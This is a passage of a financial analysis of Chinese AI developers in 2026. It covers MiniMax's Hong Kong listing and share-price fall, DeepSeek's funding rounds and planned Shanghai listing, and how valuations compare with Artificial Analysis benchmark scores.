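MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, the day after Zhipu. In July, a lock-up expired, leaving investors who held nearly half the company free to sell, and the share price fell almost 40% in three trading days. That expiry was bigger than the one Zhipu faces in January 2027.

MiniMax is also the listed company that most resembles Moonshot before K3. MiniMax's ARR passed $300 million in May, and at the end of that month the market valued the company at HK$263 billion (about $34 billion). Moonshot reported ARR of $300 million for June, and investors valued it at $31.5 billion in July. By 4 December, MiniMax's market value had fallen to about $7 billion.

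Yan Junjie and Yun Yeyi founded Shanghai-based MiniMax and built it around consumer apps. These include Talkie and its Chinese counterpart Xingye, where people chat with AI companions, and Hailuo AI, which generates video. The company also develops language, speech and music models. In the first nine months of 2025, 73% of its revenue came from abroad, including 24% from Singapore and 20% from the United States, according to iTiger's *MiniMax's IPO Prospectus Reveals Alliance with Alibaba, Holding 13.66% Indirect Stake*.

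In the first half of 2026, API and enterprise services brought in 63% of MiniMax's revenue, up from 30% a year earlier, and the foreign share of revenue fell to 61%.

### A Cayman parent without a VIE

MiniMax's parent is a Cayman Islands company. MiniMax ended its VIE contracts in June 2025, according to its draft prospectus, although it is sometimes counted as a VIE listing. A subsidiary of the parent paid 9.9 million yuan ($1.4 million) for the company it had controlled by contract. Two new companies, owned by Yan and an employee, took over two web domains and the licences that foreign ownership rules restrict, and now provide support services for MiniMax's apps.

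MiniMax was therefore able to list with its offshore parent but without a VIE. Within about two months, the CSRC was advising other companies to give up their offshore parents, so Moonshot could not count on the same compromise.

The parent's share structure also keeps the founders in control. Their shares carry ten votes each on most matters, so at the end of October they had 23% of the shares and about 75% of the votes, based on MiniMax's monthly share filing.

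### The offering and the accounts

MiniMax sold 29.2 million shares at HK$165, the top of its price range, and raised HK$4.82 billion ($619 million), according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO*. Liao (2025), in *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*, put the valuation at up to HK$50.4 billion ($6.5 billion). MiniMax listed under Chapter 18C as a pre-commercial company. Its 2024 revenue was equivalent to about HK$238 million, just short of the HK$250 million needed to qualify as a commercial company.

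Yu's *MiniMax shares double in Hong Kong debut after US$619m IPO* reported that individual investors applied for more than 1,830 times the shares available to them, and that the stock closed its first day up 109%. Earlier backers had paid between $1.69 a share in December 2021 and $15.14 in August 2025. The offer price was about $21, so even those who invested in August 2025 had a gain of about 40% before trading began.

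MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* give these figures:

| Million US dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0 | 3.5 | 30.5 | 79.0 | 116.6 |
| Gross margin | – | −25% | 12% | 25% | 18% |
| Net loss | 74 | 269 | 465 | 1,872 | 358 |
| Adjusted net loss | 12 | 89 | 244 | 251 | 293 |

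Most of MiniMax's 2025 net loss was a non-cash accounting charge. MiniMax had to treat its investors' preferred shares as a debt, so it booked a loss as those shares became more valuable. The preferred shares became ordinary shares at the listing. Moonshot could report a much larger charge of this kind in its prospectus, because its valuation has risen so quickly.

MiniMax reported a gross margin of 18% for the first half of 2026, up from 12% a year earlier. But subtracting the first half of 2025 from the full year gives a margin of about 34% for the second half. From that half to the next, the margin nearly halved while revenue more than doubled. MiniMax was also spending $2.50 on research and development for every dollar of revenue.

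MiniMax's ARR doubled from $150 million in February to more than $300 million in May, and its accounts support those figures. They imply monthly revenue of $12.5 million in February and $25 million in May, or growth of 26% a month. At that rate from January to June, the half-year's revenue would have been:

9.9 + 12.5 + 15.7 + 19.8 + 25.0 + 31.5 = $114.4 million

MiniMax reported $116.6 million in revenue. This shows that a fast-growing Chinese developer's ARR can be close to the revenue it later books, though it doesn't verify Moonshot's ARR.

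### The share price in 2026

MiniMax's stock peaked at HK$1,330 in March, when the company was worth more than HK$410 billion, according to 第一财经's *MiniMax解禁首日大跌20%，市值跌破千亿港元* (2026). That was about $52 billion, slightly more than Moonshot's valuation in its last private round. By early September, press reports put MiniMax's value at about $15 billion, 55% less than at the end of May. The share price fell more over that period, by about 60%, because the company had issued new shares.

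The stock fell below its offer price on 22 October and reached its low on 25 November, then recovered sharply. On the evening of 3 December MiniMax released M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters, nearly as many as K3. The shares rose as much as 48% the next morning and closed up more than 17%, 第一财经's *港股收盘丨恒指跌1.17% MINIMAX-W收涨超17%* (2026) reported. The morning's high was HK$195.80, according to now財經's *【輪證泰度】MiniMax公布新模型M4 兩日飆逾六成* (2026). Together with the percentage gains, that implies a close of about HK$155.

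| Date in 2026 | Share price | Market value | Market value ÷ ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January, offer price | HK$165 | $6.5 billion | – |
| March, peak | HK$1,330 | $52 billion | 350 |
| End of May | About HK$839 | $34 billion | 112 |
| 13 July | HK$222.60 | $8.9 billion | 30 |
| Early September | About HK$335 | $15 billion | 50 |
| 25 November, low | HK$87.40 | $3.9 billion | 13 |
| 4 December | About HK$155 | $7.0 billion | 23 |

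The March ratio uses February's ARR, and the later ones use $300 million. MiniMax does not appear to have published a newer figure by early December. Its sales have probably grown since May, so the autumn ratios are likely too high. In July, Goldman Sachs reported that MiniMax's managers were confident of reaching an ARR of $1 billion by the end of 2026. At that ARR, the 4 December ratio would be 7.

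### The lock-up expiry

A share price can fall on the day a lock-up expires, even though the date is known in advance and the price should in theory already reflect it, because nobody knows how many holders will sell. Venture funds eventually have to return cash to their own investors, so some sell even if they like the company. Other investors may wait to see how much stock comes onto the market before they buy.

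MiniMax's lock-up expiry on 9 July raised the tradable portion of the company from under 6% to about 50%, according to 金融界's *解禁首日雪崩！MINIMAX-W盘中大跌近20%* (2026). Most accounts say it freed 146 million shares, though 财新网's *逾48%股本解禁流通 MiniMax解禁首日股价下跌18%* (2026) says 153 million. The stock fell 18% that day, even though more than 80% of the early shareholders and cornerstone investors had said they would keep their holdings.

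Most holders of the newly freed shares probably kept them that day. Investors had traded 14.5 million shares by mid-afternoon, four times the previous day's total but only a tenth of the number freed. A few sellers were enough to move the price because buyers were scarce.

The stock fell almost 10% the next day, closing at about HK$269, probably because MiniMax announced that it was selling 35.6 million new shares at HK$268. The company was also issuing HK$6.5 billion ($830 million) of bonds convertible at HK$335 a share. The stock dropped another 17% on 13 July.

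证券时报's *MiniMax三天重挫近40%，跌破上市开盘价！原因是* (2026) also attributes MiniMax's fall to a lack of mainland buyers. Mainland investors can buy Hong Kong stocks only through Stock Connect, a trading link that imposes a longer wait on companies whose founders have extra votes. Zhipu had joined Stock Connect in June. MiniMax later gained access too, but its share price fell 20.5% over three days in mid-November, even though mainland investors bought HK$596 million more of its shares than they sold.

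The lock-up's effect also seems to have faded. By 27 August the stock was back at HK$314, as Yicai's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026) reported, and had recovered about two-thirds of July's three-day loss. The stock had already dropped 73% from its March peak before the lock-up expired. Some investors may have sold early to get ahead of the expected selling, but that can hardly explain a fall of this size.

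### Competition, results and sector selling

Competition explains more of the fall in June. MiniMax released its M3 model on 1 June to a mixed reception, and some developers objected to its pricing. The stock lost more than 15% that day. Citi later linked the falling share price to the weak response to M3 and to doubts about whether users would stay and how MiniMax would make money from them. The bank cut its target price to HK$533, which was still 47% above the market price two days later.

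Other technology stocks were also falling. On one day in early June, MiniMax lost more than 16%, Zhipu more than 9% and the chipmaker SMIC more than 7%, according to 第一财经's *港股收盘｜恒指跌1.15% MINIMAX跌超16%*. But from the end of May to the eve of the lock-up expiry, MiniMax's stock fell 57% while Zhipu's fell only about a tenth, so most of MiniMax's decline must have come from problems of its own.

From early September to late November, MiniMax's shares fell 74% and Zhipu's about 70%, which suggests selling across the sector. 证券时报's *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026) describes investors in Hong Kong becoming less willing to take risks. Moonshot may also have contributed. Shares in both companies fell sharply on the day in October when Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to IT-Times' *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026).

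The evidence that MiniMax's results caused the fall is weak. Revenue for 2025 was 11% higher than analysts expected, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026). The stock reached its peak later in March, and it also rose after the interim results in August, even though the adjusted loss had more than doubled. Losses matter indirectly, because they force MiniMax to keep selling shares. By July, the company had spent 77% of the IPO money set aside for infrastructure and model development.

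### The plan for a mainland listing

On 30 May, MiniMax registered for the coaching that precedes a mainland listing and was considering the STAR Market, according to headlines carried with 第一财经's *MINIMAX-W解禁首日跌20%* (2026). By early December there appeared to be no public sign that it had finished the coaching or applied to the Shanghai exchange.

MiniMax's Cayman parent need not rule out a listing, since SMIC, also a Cayman company, listed on the STAR Market in 2020. The fall in MiniMax's share price is a more obvious obstacle. To raise $1 billion at the end of May, the company would have had to give new investors a stake of about 3%, compared with 12.5% at the 4 December price.

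### What carries over to Moonshot

MiniMax and Moonshot looked similar in early summer, but MiniMax's M3 then disappointed customers while Moonshot's K3 sold very well. One weak release could undo much of the gain in Moonshot's valuation, so an investor who buys at $50 billion is betting that its next models will do as well as K3.

MiniMax's current price is also an argument against a $50 billion valuation. At MiniMax's multiple of 23 times ARR, Moonshot would have been worth about $23 billion based on its August sales, and would be worth $46 billion if it reached its year-end ARR target of $2 billion. Both figures would be lower if MiniMax's ARR has grown since May. However, Hong Kong investors paid 82 times MiniMax's 2025 revenue at the January offer price. A $50 billion valuation would be a lower multiple for Moonshot, at nearly 70 times its 2026 revenue, if it meets its target.

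M4 also costs around a quarter of what Moonshot charges for K3, at $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens. If customers find M4 good enough, Moonshot may have to cut its prices or accept slower growth. 证券时报's *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署* reports that M4 runs on Huawei and Alibaba chips and that MiniMax plans to release its weights within weeks.

When Moonshot lists, investors in its last private round could lose any preferred-share protections they have, a risk that IPO buyers don't face. MiniMax's private backers had already lost theirs and held ordinary shares when the stock fell to its low of HK$87.40. That was about $11 a share, less than they had paid in December 2024 and August 2025.

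Moonshot's shares should become tradable more gradually, as Zhipu's have. Zhipu's stock rose more than 13% on the day its cornerstone investors became free to sell. Moonshot would face a larger test later, when its early shareholders could sell too. If 46% of Moonshot became tradable then, as happened at MiniMax, those shares would be worth $23 billion at its current valuation, more than four times the most it reportedly hopes to raise in its IPO.

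## DeepSeek's funding and its plan to list in Shanghai

Between June and October 2026, DeepSeek raised about 156 billion yuan ($23 billion) in two rounds, the second of which valued it at about $90 billion, compared with Moonshot's $50 billion. DeepSeek made most of its first outside investors agree to wait five years before selling their shares. MiniMax's share price collapsed when its early investors became free to sell. DeepSeek could insist on the wait because it had operated without outside money since 2023 and more investors wanted to join than it needed.

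### Why DeepSeek took outside money

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, his quantitative hedge fund, so no outside shareholder could press him to earn more. For years its policy was "no fundraising, no IPO, and no commercialization", according to *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (Sun, 2026). DeepSeek gave away its chat app and model weights, and Sacra estimates its 2025 revenue at only about $7 million.

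The Information reported that Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, alarmed DeepSeek and prompted it to raise money. DeepSeek was also losing staff and facing much higher computing costs.

DeepSeek had only about 300 employees in September, and ByteDance and Xiaomi had hired away some of its researchers. These rivals can offer shares with a known value, while a stake in a company that has never sold shares to outsiders is much harder to value and gives employees little reason to turn down another job. A funding round gives the shares a price, and an IPO eventually lets employees sell them. Liang hopes to use money from the listing to offer core researchers more attractive equity, according to 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (2026), which relays Reuters.

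The first version of the round fits this explanation. In April, the reported plan was to raise at least $300 million at a $10 billion valuation, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* (2026). That amount would have bought little computing power, but the round would have set a price for employees' shares.

By June, the round had grown to about 25 times that size, which suggests that computing had become the main reason. *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO* (Li, 2026) attributes the change of course to surging computing costs. DeepSeek is building a data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. It is also reportedly planning computing sites that use a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and designing its own chips for running models. An analyst cited in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to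 raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) expected most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion parameters in 2027. DeepSeek was thought to be training a model with about 2 trillion, so growth on that scale could raise computing budgets several times over.

Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, argues that DeepSeek didn't really need outside funds, because High-Flyer could pay for years of research. That was probably true while DeepSeek was mainly a research laboratory, and Liang had enough money to put almost $3 billion into the June round. But the second round raised five times that amount, and even a successful hedge fund would struggle to keep paying for data centres on this scale.

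### The terms of the June round

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in its first outside funding round, which closed in mid-June. Liang contributed about 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and an affiliated fund a combined 5 billion.

Liang's contribution is weak evidence of what DeepSeek was worth. He already owned most of the company, so overpaying for new shares would mostly have benefited him as an existing shareholder. Only the outside investors, who put in about 31 billion yuan, had a strong reason to bargain over the price.

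Most of the outside investors put their money into a limited partnership that holds DeepSeek shares for them. As limited partners, they receive a share of the returns, but Liang manages the partnership and makes its decisions, so they have no votes in DeepSeek. They also agreed to a five-year lock-up. In return, Sun reports, they get preferential access to financial information and priority in later funding rounds.

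The exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund that also invested in Moonshot. It put about 1 billion yuan directly into DeepSeek, with voting rights and no lock-up. Liang's team also checked who was behind every participating fund, to keep shares from going to unknown owners.

According to Sun, Liang wanted these terms so that he could keep control and exclude anyone hoping for a quick profit. He had told investors that DeepSeek would put research towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks, before short-term profit, and would keep releasing open models. Investors who later disagree cannot vote against him or sell their stakes.

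Tencent and CATL may not mind this much, because both have business reasons to invest. Tencent uses DeepSeek's models in its Yuanbao app, and CATL wants to supply energy storage to AI data centres. A venture fund gives up more, because it has to return money to its own investors.

Preferred-share protections usually make a headline valuation too high, but DeepSeek's investors accepted worse terms than ordinary shareholders usually get. An investor willing to pay 100 yuan for a share with a vote might pay only 80 yuan for one with no vote and a five-year lock-up. The June price may therefore understate the value of Liang's own shares, unless Tencent and CATL paid extra for the business relationship.

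### Was DeepSeek worth 350, 400 or 450 billion yuan in June?

Reports of the June valuation differ by more than 100 billion yuan. Capacity's *DeepSeek eyes $74bn valuation in fresh funding round ahead of China IPO* (2026), citing Reuters, gives a post-money figure of about 450 billion yuan. 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026) puts it close to 400 billion, and 东方财富网's *千亿融资落定！DeepSeek完成工商变更* (2026) puts it at about 330 billion.

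The best evidence of DeepSeek's valuation is a July filing by Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker. A Korrun subsidiary had invested in DeepSeek indirectly through a private equity fund, so Korrun had to disclose the deal to its shareholders. The filing gave a post-money valuation of more than 350 billion yuan ($52 billion), according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). Sacra gives the exact figure as 350.88 billion yuan. Higher figures came from anonymous sources, whereas a listed company can face penalties for a false filing.

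DeepSeek's entry in the company registry, updated in November, supports Korrun's figure. Ownership of a Chinese limited company is measured in registered capital, which works much like a number of shares. The second round increased DeepSeek's registered capital from 16.4475 million to 19.9187 million yuan, and the June investors' partnership then held 7.04%. Its stake before that round must have been larger:

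7.0364% × 19.9187 ÷ 16.4475 = 8.52%

Without the money from Liang and the state fund, the June investors had paid about 30 billion yuan:

30 ÷ 8.52% = 352 billion yuan

At a valuation of 400 billion yuan, they would have received only 7.5%, and at 450 billion only 6.7%. The June valuation was therefore about 350 billion yuan, including the new money.

### What closed in the autumn

DeepSeek was seeking more money within a month of its first round. *China’s DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (Jiang, 2026) describes investors rushing to invest. In mid-July, Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek wanted a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion yuan, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：Deepseek准备最快今年申请IPO* (2026). Other sources told the Chinese magazine Caijing that the valuation was about 500 billion yuan, and that DeepSeek hoped to raise 50 billion yuan and planned to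 sign the agreements in late August.

DeepSeek's funding round took longer than planned and doubled in size. On 9 September, 智通财经's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO* (2026) still put it at 50 billion yuan. By 6 October, it had grown to between 80 and 100 billion yuan, led by Tencent and CATL, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO after $50 billion valuation* (2026). On 22 October, a source told Shanghai Securities News that the target was now about 100 billion yuan, and the paper reported that the round could close within days. The Wall Street Journal reported the same day that DeepSeek had already completed a $15 billion round, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

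The registry change became public on 19 November. It shows that 31 outside investors joined a second partnership, which holds 17.27% of DeepSeek, according to Caixin's *夜读精选｜DeepSeek完成工商变更 千亿融资落地* (2026) and 东方财富网. DeepSeek has not disclosed how much the investors paid. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) cites earlier reports of a final target of about 105.5 billion yuan and gives a post-money valuation of 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion).

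The amount can be checked by assuming that investors paid the 500 billion yuan pre-money price reported since July:

money raised = 500 × (19.9187 − 16.4475) ÷ 16.4475 = 105.5 billion yuan

post-money valuation = 500 + 105.5 = 605.5 billion yuan, or about $90 billion

This matches the reported amount, but the valuation is 10 billion yuan lower than the one Yicai Global reported. The lower figure is probably right. If DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan at a post-money valuation of 615.5 billion, the new shares would be 17.1% of the company, but the registry shows 17.4%. The calculation also gives unusually round sums for the largest investors, such as 10 billion yuan for Tencent and 8 billion for China Mobile.

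Sacra cites the data firm Crunchbase, which counted $15.9 billion raised at a $90 billion valuation. At November's exchange rate, 105.5 billion yuan is $15.7 billion, so Crunchbase was almost certainly counting the same round. The "80 to 100 billion yuan" figure from early October was for an earlier stage of that round. The registry doesn't show whether all the cash has arrived, because shareholders in Chinese companies can register a stake before they pay for it in full.

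In the table, the June amounts come from 金融界. The autumn amounts are calculated from the investors' percentages in 东方财富网 and the 500 billion yuan price.

| Investor | June, billion yuan | Autumn, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | – |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL and affiliated funds | 5 | 10 |
| China Mobile | – | 8 |
| CITIC Securities | – | 8 |
| Monolith | 3 | 7.5 |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1 | 1 |
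| Others | 12 | 61 |
| Total | 51 | 105.5 |

DeepSeek's share price rose about 42% between the two rounds (500 ÷ 351). Moonshot's rose by about the same percentage between July and October, if its $50 billion valuation was pre-money.

The two valuations are not fully independent, because Tencent, China Mobile, Meituan, IDG Capital, Gaorong, CPE and the state AI fund all own stakes in both companies. If these investors are too optimistic about Chinese AI, both valuations are too high, and DeepSeek's $90 billion valuation is poor evidence that Moonshot is worth $50 billion.

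Liang gave up very little control. The newspaper Securities Times calculated that he still owns about 67% of DeepSeek, directly and through other entities. He also controls the new partnership's general partner. The state fund, the only outside investor that reportedly has voting rights, owns 0.39%.

### ARR of nearly $500 million and revenue of $71 million

In mid-July, The Information reported that DeepSeek's annualised revenue, or ARR, had passed $400 million and was nearing $500 million. Six weeks later, it reported that the company's revenue for the first seven months of 2026 was about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million). Per month, the two figures are far apart:

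ARR: $400–500 million ÷ 12 = $33–42 million a month

recognised revenue: $70.7 million ÷ 7 = $10.1 million a month

Most of the difference comes from growth. ARR is based on the latest sales, while the seven-month average includes January, when DeepSeek was selling very little. Sacra puts ARR at $12 million at the end of 2025, or $1 million a month, and at $450 million in July, or $37.5 million a month. If revenue grew at a steady rate between those two points, it rose by 68% a month. From January to July, DeepSeek would then have earned:

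1.7 + 2.8 + 4.7 + 7.9 + 13.3 + 22.3 + 37.5 = about $90 million

That is much closer to $70.7 million, but still about $20 million too high. The lowest reported ARR, $400 million, gives a total of $82 million and narrows the gap to $11 million.

One possible explanation is that revenue jumped in July. If DeepSeek earned $37.5 million that month, it earned only $33 million in the previous six months. If revenue grew steadily through June, it would have been about $12 million that month, and July's would have been three times as high.

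The first report appeared on 14 July, so it must have been based on sales from June or the first days of July. June's sales cannot have been high enough. If DeepSeek had earned $33 million in both June and July, only about $4 million would be left for January to May, which is less per month than it was earning in December. DeepSeek, or the people who spoke to The Information, may therefore have extrapolated a year's sales from a few strong days or weeks.

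Prepayment could also explain some of the gap. DeepSeek's API customers add money to a balance and spend it as they use the models, and the company can count only the spent money as revenue. An ARR based on payments would be higher than one based on use. None of the reports specifies which basis DeepSeek used.

If monthly revenue started at $1 million in December and grew at a steady rate to total $70.7 million by the end of July, ARR in July would be about $330 million. The reported range is a fifth to a half higher. The very fast growth still looks real. DeepSeek's weekly usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, rose 34-fold between early January and late July, according to Sacra. However, OpenRouter handles only part of the demand for DeepSeek's models, and some of the requests it passes on may go to other companies that run DeepSeek's open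 weights.

DeepSeek's figures fit together noticeably less well than those of MiniMax, whose accounts matched its ARR to within about 2%. Moonshot's August ARR of more than $1 billion, from the weeks after K3's launch, could have the same weakness.

DeepSeek's sales have grown a lot since. Sacra estimates its ARR at $500 million in August and $1 billion in September. In late summer the company raised its prices to between 2.3 and 4.5 times their previous level, so ARR could have doubled without any increase in use. DeepSeek's autumn valuation was about 90 times its September ARR, whereas Moonshot's was 50 times its August ARR.

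DeepSeek lost about 715 million yuan ($106 million) in the first seven months of 2026, or 1.5 yuan for every yuan of revenue. That is small for this industry, since Zhipu lost nearly three times as much in six months. If DeepSeek kept losing money at the same rate, the autumn round alone would cover its losses for more than 80 years. Investors are clearly paying for computing that DeepSeek has yet to buy, and its costs will be much higher once it does.

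DeepSeek's gross margin on API sales was reportedly 82.9%, compared with 24.6% at Zhipu. Its models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which keeps costs down. But the margin figure is unaudited, and it presumably leaves out the cost of running the free chat app, which earns nothing. Demand for computing is also rising quickly. Harness, DeepSeek's open-source application for running AI agents, had 1.54 million daily users on the company's own servers in early November, up from about 271,000 at the end of September.

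### The plan for the STAR Market

Bloomberg's sources said in July that DeepSeek was working with accountants to finish its financial statements by the end of December and would then apply to list in late 2026 or early 2027. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* gives the same timetable and adds that the company aimed to start trading in 2027.

On 9 September, Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities for pre-listing coaching. The same day, a source told the Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald that CITIC was examining the company's business and accounts but had not signed a formal coaching agreement, according to 金融界. CITIC then invested about 8 billion yuan in the autumn round. If CITIC also sponsors the listing, it will have to vouch for the accuracy of the prospectus while standing to gain from a high share price.

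In October, The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek could list in early 2027, sooner than previously reported. By early December, there appeared to be no public sign that DeepSeek had begun formal coaching, which normally takes at least three months. Even if it starts in December, it could hardly apply before March. The exchange would then have to review the application, and the CSRC would have to register the offering. A listing in the first quarter looks very unlikely, and one in the second quarter would need an unusually fast review.

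DeepSeek adjusted the terms of its second round to suit a mainland listing. The lock-up for new investors was expected to fall from five years to three, according to 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026), which carries a report by Tencent's technology news site. Three years is also the minimum under CSRC rules for anyone who buys new shares in the twelve months before a company applies for a mainland IPO. If DeepSeek applies by mid-June 2027, the rule will also cover the state AI fund, even though the fund's contract has no lock-up.

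Almost none of DeepSeek's existing shares could then trade before the middle of 2029, and most of the June investors would have to wait until 2031. MiniMax's investors had to wait only six months. The STAR Market normally requires a large company to offer at least 10% of its shares. At a pre-IPO value of 605.5 billion yuan, DeepSeek would therefore have to raise about 67 billion yuan ($10 billion), twice the most that Moonshot reportedly hopes to raise. DeepSeek would start with a larger share of the company publicly held than Zhipu did, but the number of tradable shares would grow very slowly.

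A person in the industry told Tencent's site that the market could value DeepSeek at between 1.5 and 2.5 trillion yuan ($220 billion to $370 billion) after the listing. The article includes no calculation to support this estimate. Zhipu did reach a market value of HK$1 trillion in June, when investors could trade only about 4% of its shares, but it has since lost more than 80% of that value.

### Why Shanghai rather than Hong Kong

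According to Gordon, Chinese technology companies tend to list on the mainland first if Beijing regards them as national champions or if they replace technology restricted by US export controls. The chip designer Moore Threads listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and the memory maker CXMT followed in July 2026 after raising $8 billion. Large internet companies still tend to prefer Hong Kong.

Regulation is one reason for choosing Shanghai. Chinese rules treat a Hong Kong listing as overseas, which requires extra approval that Gordon notes may be hard to get for a company working on strategic technology. A mainland IPO also needs the CSRC's consent, but DeepSeek would not have to persuade Beijing to let an important AI company sell shares outside the mainland. The CSRC has also promised loss-making AI developers an easier route onto the STAR Market, the route Zhipu hopes to use.

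Price may be another reason to list in Shanghai. Mainland investors often pay more for technology shares, and MiniMax's stock was trading below its offer price in Hong Kong in early December.

Shanghai's main disadvantage is that foreign funds have less access to it. This matters little to DeepSeek, which had no foreign venture investors before June and has since raised money almost entirely from Chinese companies and funds. Moonshot raised dollars from its earliest days, and its backers will eventually want to sell their shares for money they can take out of China. Hong Kong is the more natural first choice for them because its currency is freely convertible into dollars.

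## Valuations compared with benchmark results in October 2026

DeepSeek's autumn funding round valued it at about $90 billion, 80% more than Moonshot. But at the end of October, Moonshot's best model scored 14 points higher than DeepSeek's on the Intelligence Index, a combined score that the research firm Artificial Analysis (2026) calculates from nine benchmarks. Differences in benchmark scores also do not explain the valuation gap between DeepSeek and MiniMax. Their best models scored the same in June, yet in mid-July DeepSeek was asking investors for a valuation of about $71 billion, eight times MiniMax's market value.

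A new model can still change what a single company is worth, as K3 seems to have done for Moonshot.

### How the index is built

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test results. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same tests, converts each result to a number between 0 and 100, and applies fixed weights. Some tests compare models' work in pairs to produce an Elo rating, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from that rating and divides by 2,000, so K3's rating of 1,496 for office work counts as 49.8%.

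The table gives the weights from Artificial Analysis' methodology page for version 4.3, used from September until 27 October, and for version 5, which replaced it. K3's results come from Artificial Analysis' page on the model, except for the two AA-Omniscience results, which date from K3's launch. Together, the weights and results reproduce K3's October score of 44.

| Test | Weight in v4.3 | K3's result | Points | Weight in v5 |
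|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% | 49.8 | 7.5 | 15% |
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks) | 10% | 52.2 | 5.2 | – |
| AutomationBench-AA (work across business apps) | 5% | 58.3 | 2.9 | 5% |
| GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 10% | 22.0 | 2.2 | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming from a command line) | 10% | 12.6 | 1.3 | 10% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 10% | 59.5 | 6.0 | – |
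| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software projects) | – | – | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | – | – | – | 15% |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 10% | 23.4 | 2.3 | 10%, harder set |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 10% | 46.9 | 4.7 | 10%, revised set |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 5% | 88.7 | 4.4 | – |
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 10% | 46 | 4.6 | 10% |
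| AA-Omniscience, avoiding invented answers | 5% | 49 | 2.5 | 5% |
| Total | 100% | | About 44 | 100% |

The weights are a matter of judgement. A customer who only wants code written has little use for a score that depends partly on physics. Nearly all the tests are in English. AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade much of the office work, although all three companies compete with the Chinese developers. Artificial Analysis spreads the grading over three models to reduce bias.

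### Why scores from different versions don't compare

Artificial Analysis revised the index repeatedly in 2026, usually because the best models were doing too well on the old tests. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In June the same model scored 43, because version 4.1 of the index had replaced several tests with harder ones and given more weight to multi-step tasks.

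K3 lost points in the same way in September. Version 4.3 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which K3 completed 85% of the tasks, with Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which it completed 12.6%. The weight stayed at 10%:

effect on K3's score = 10% × (12.6 − 85.0) = −7.2 points

This one replacement explains more than half of K3's drop from 57 in July to 44 in October, even though K3 had not become worse at programming.

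Version 5 also changed the gaps between models' scores. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57, while Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fell from 55 to 46. Within a few days of its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 3 points behind the leader to 12.

The new index's greater weight on science seems to have lowered K3.1 Pro's score more than its use of private questions or answers, which developers cannot train on. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the index, but K3.1 Pro was furthest behind on two tests outside that 60%. It scored 37% on the revised Humanity's Last Exam, against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. It had the best result of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%.

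### K3's three months on the index

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that K3 scored 57 at its launch in July, behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had scored 60 on the same version of the benchmark in June. K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol and about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8, but it was slow, taking nearly an hour for each AA-Briefcase task.

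By 6 August Claude Opus 5 led with 63, so K3 could be no higher than fourth. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 followed in mid-August. Deccan Chronicle's *Z.ai to Rival Anthropic, OpenAI in Coding With New AI Model* (2026), a Bloomberg story from 14 August, presented it as a competitor to the leading American companies in coding.

GLM-5.3 scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*, but on version 4.1.1 of the index, an update that raised scores slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GLM-5.2, for example, went from 51 to 53. If K3 gained the same two points, GLM-5.3 beat it by only one, about four weeks after K3's launch.

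Zhipu's cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash was probably a bigger threat to Moonshot's sales. It scored 57 at $0.09 per task in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash*. Even allowing for the change of version, Zhipu came close to K3's performance at a tenth of the cost.

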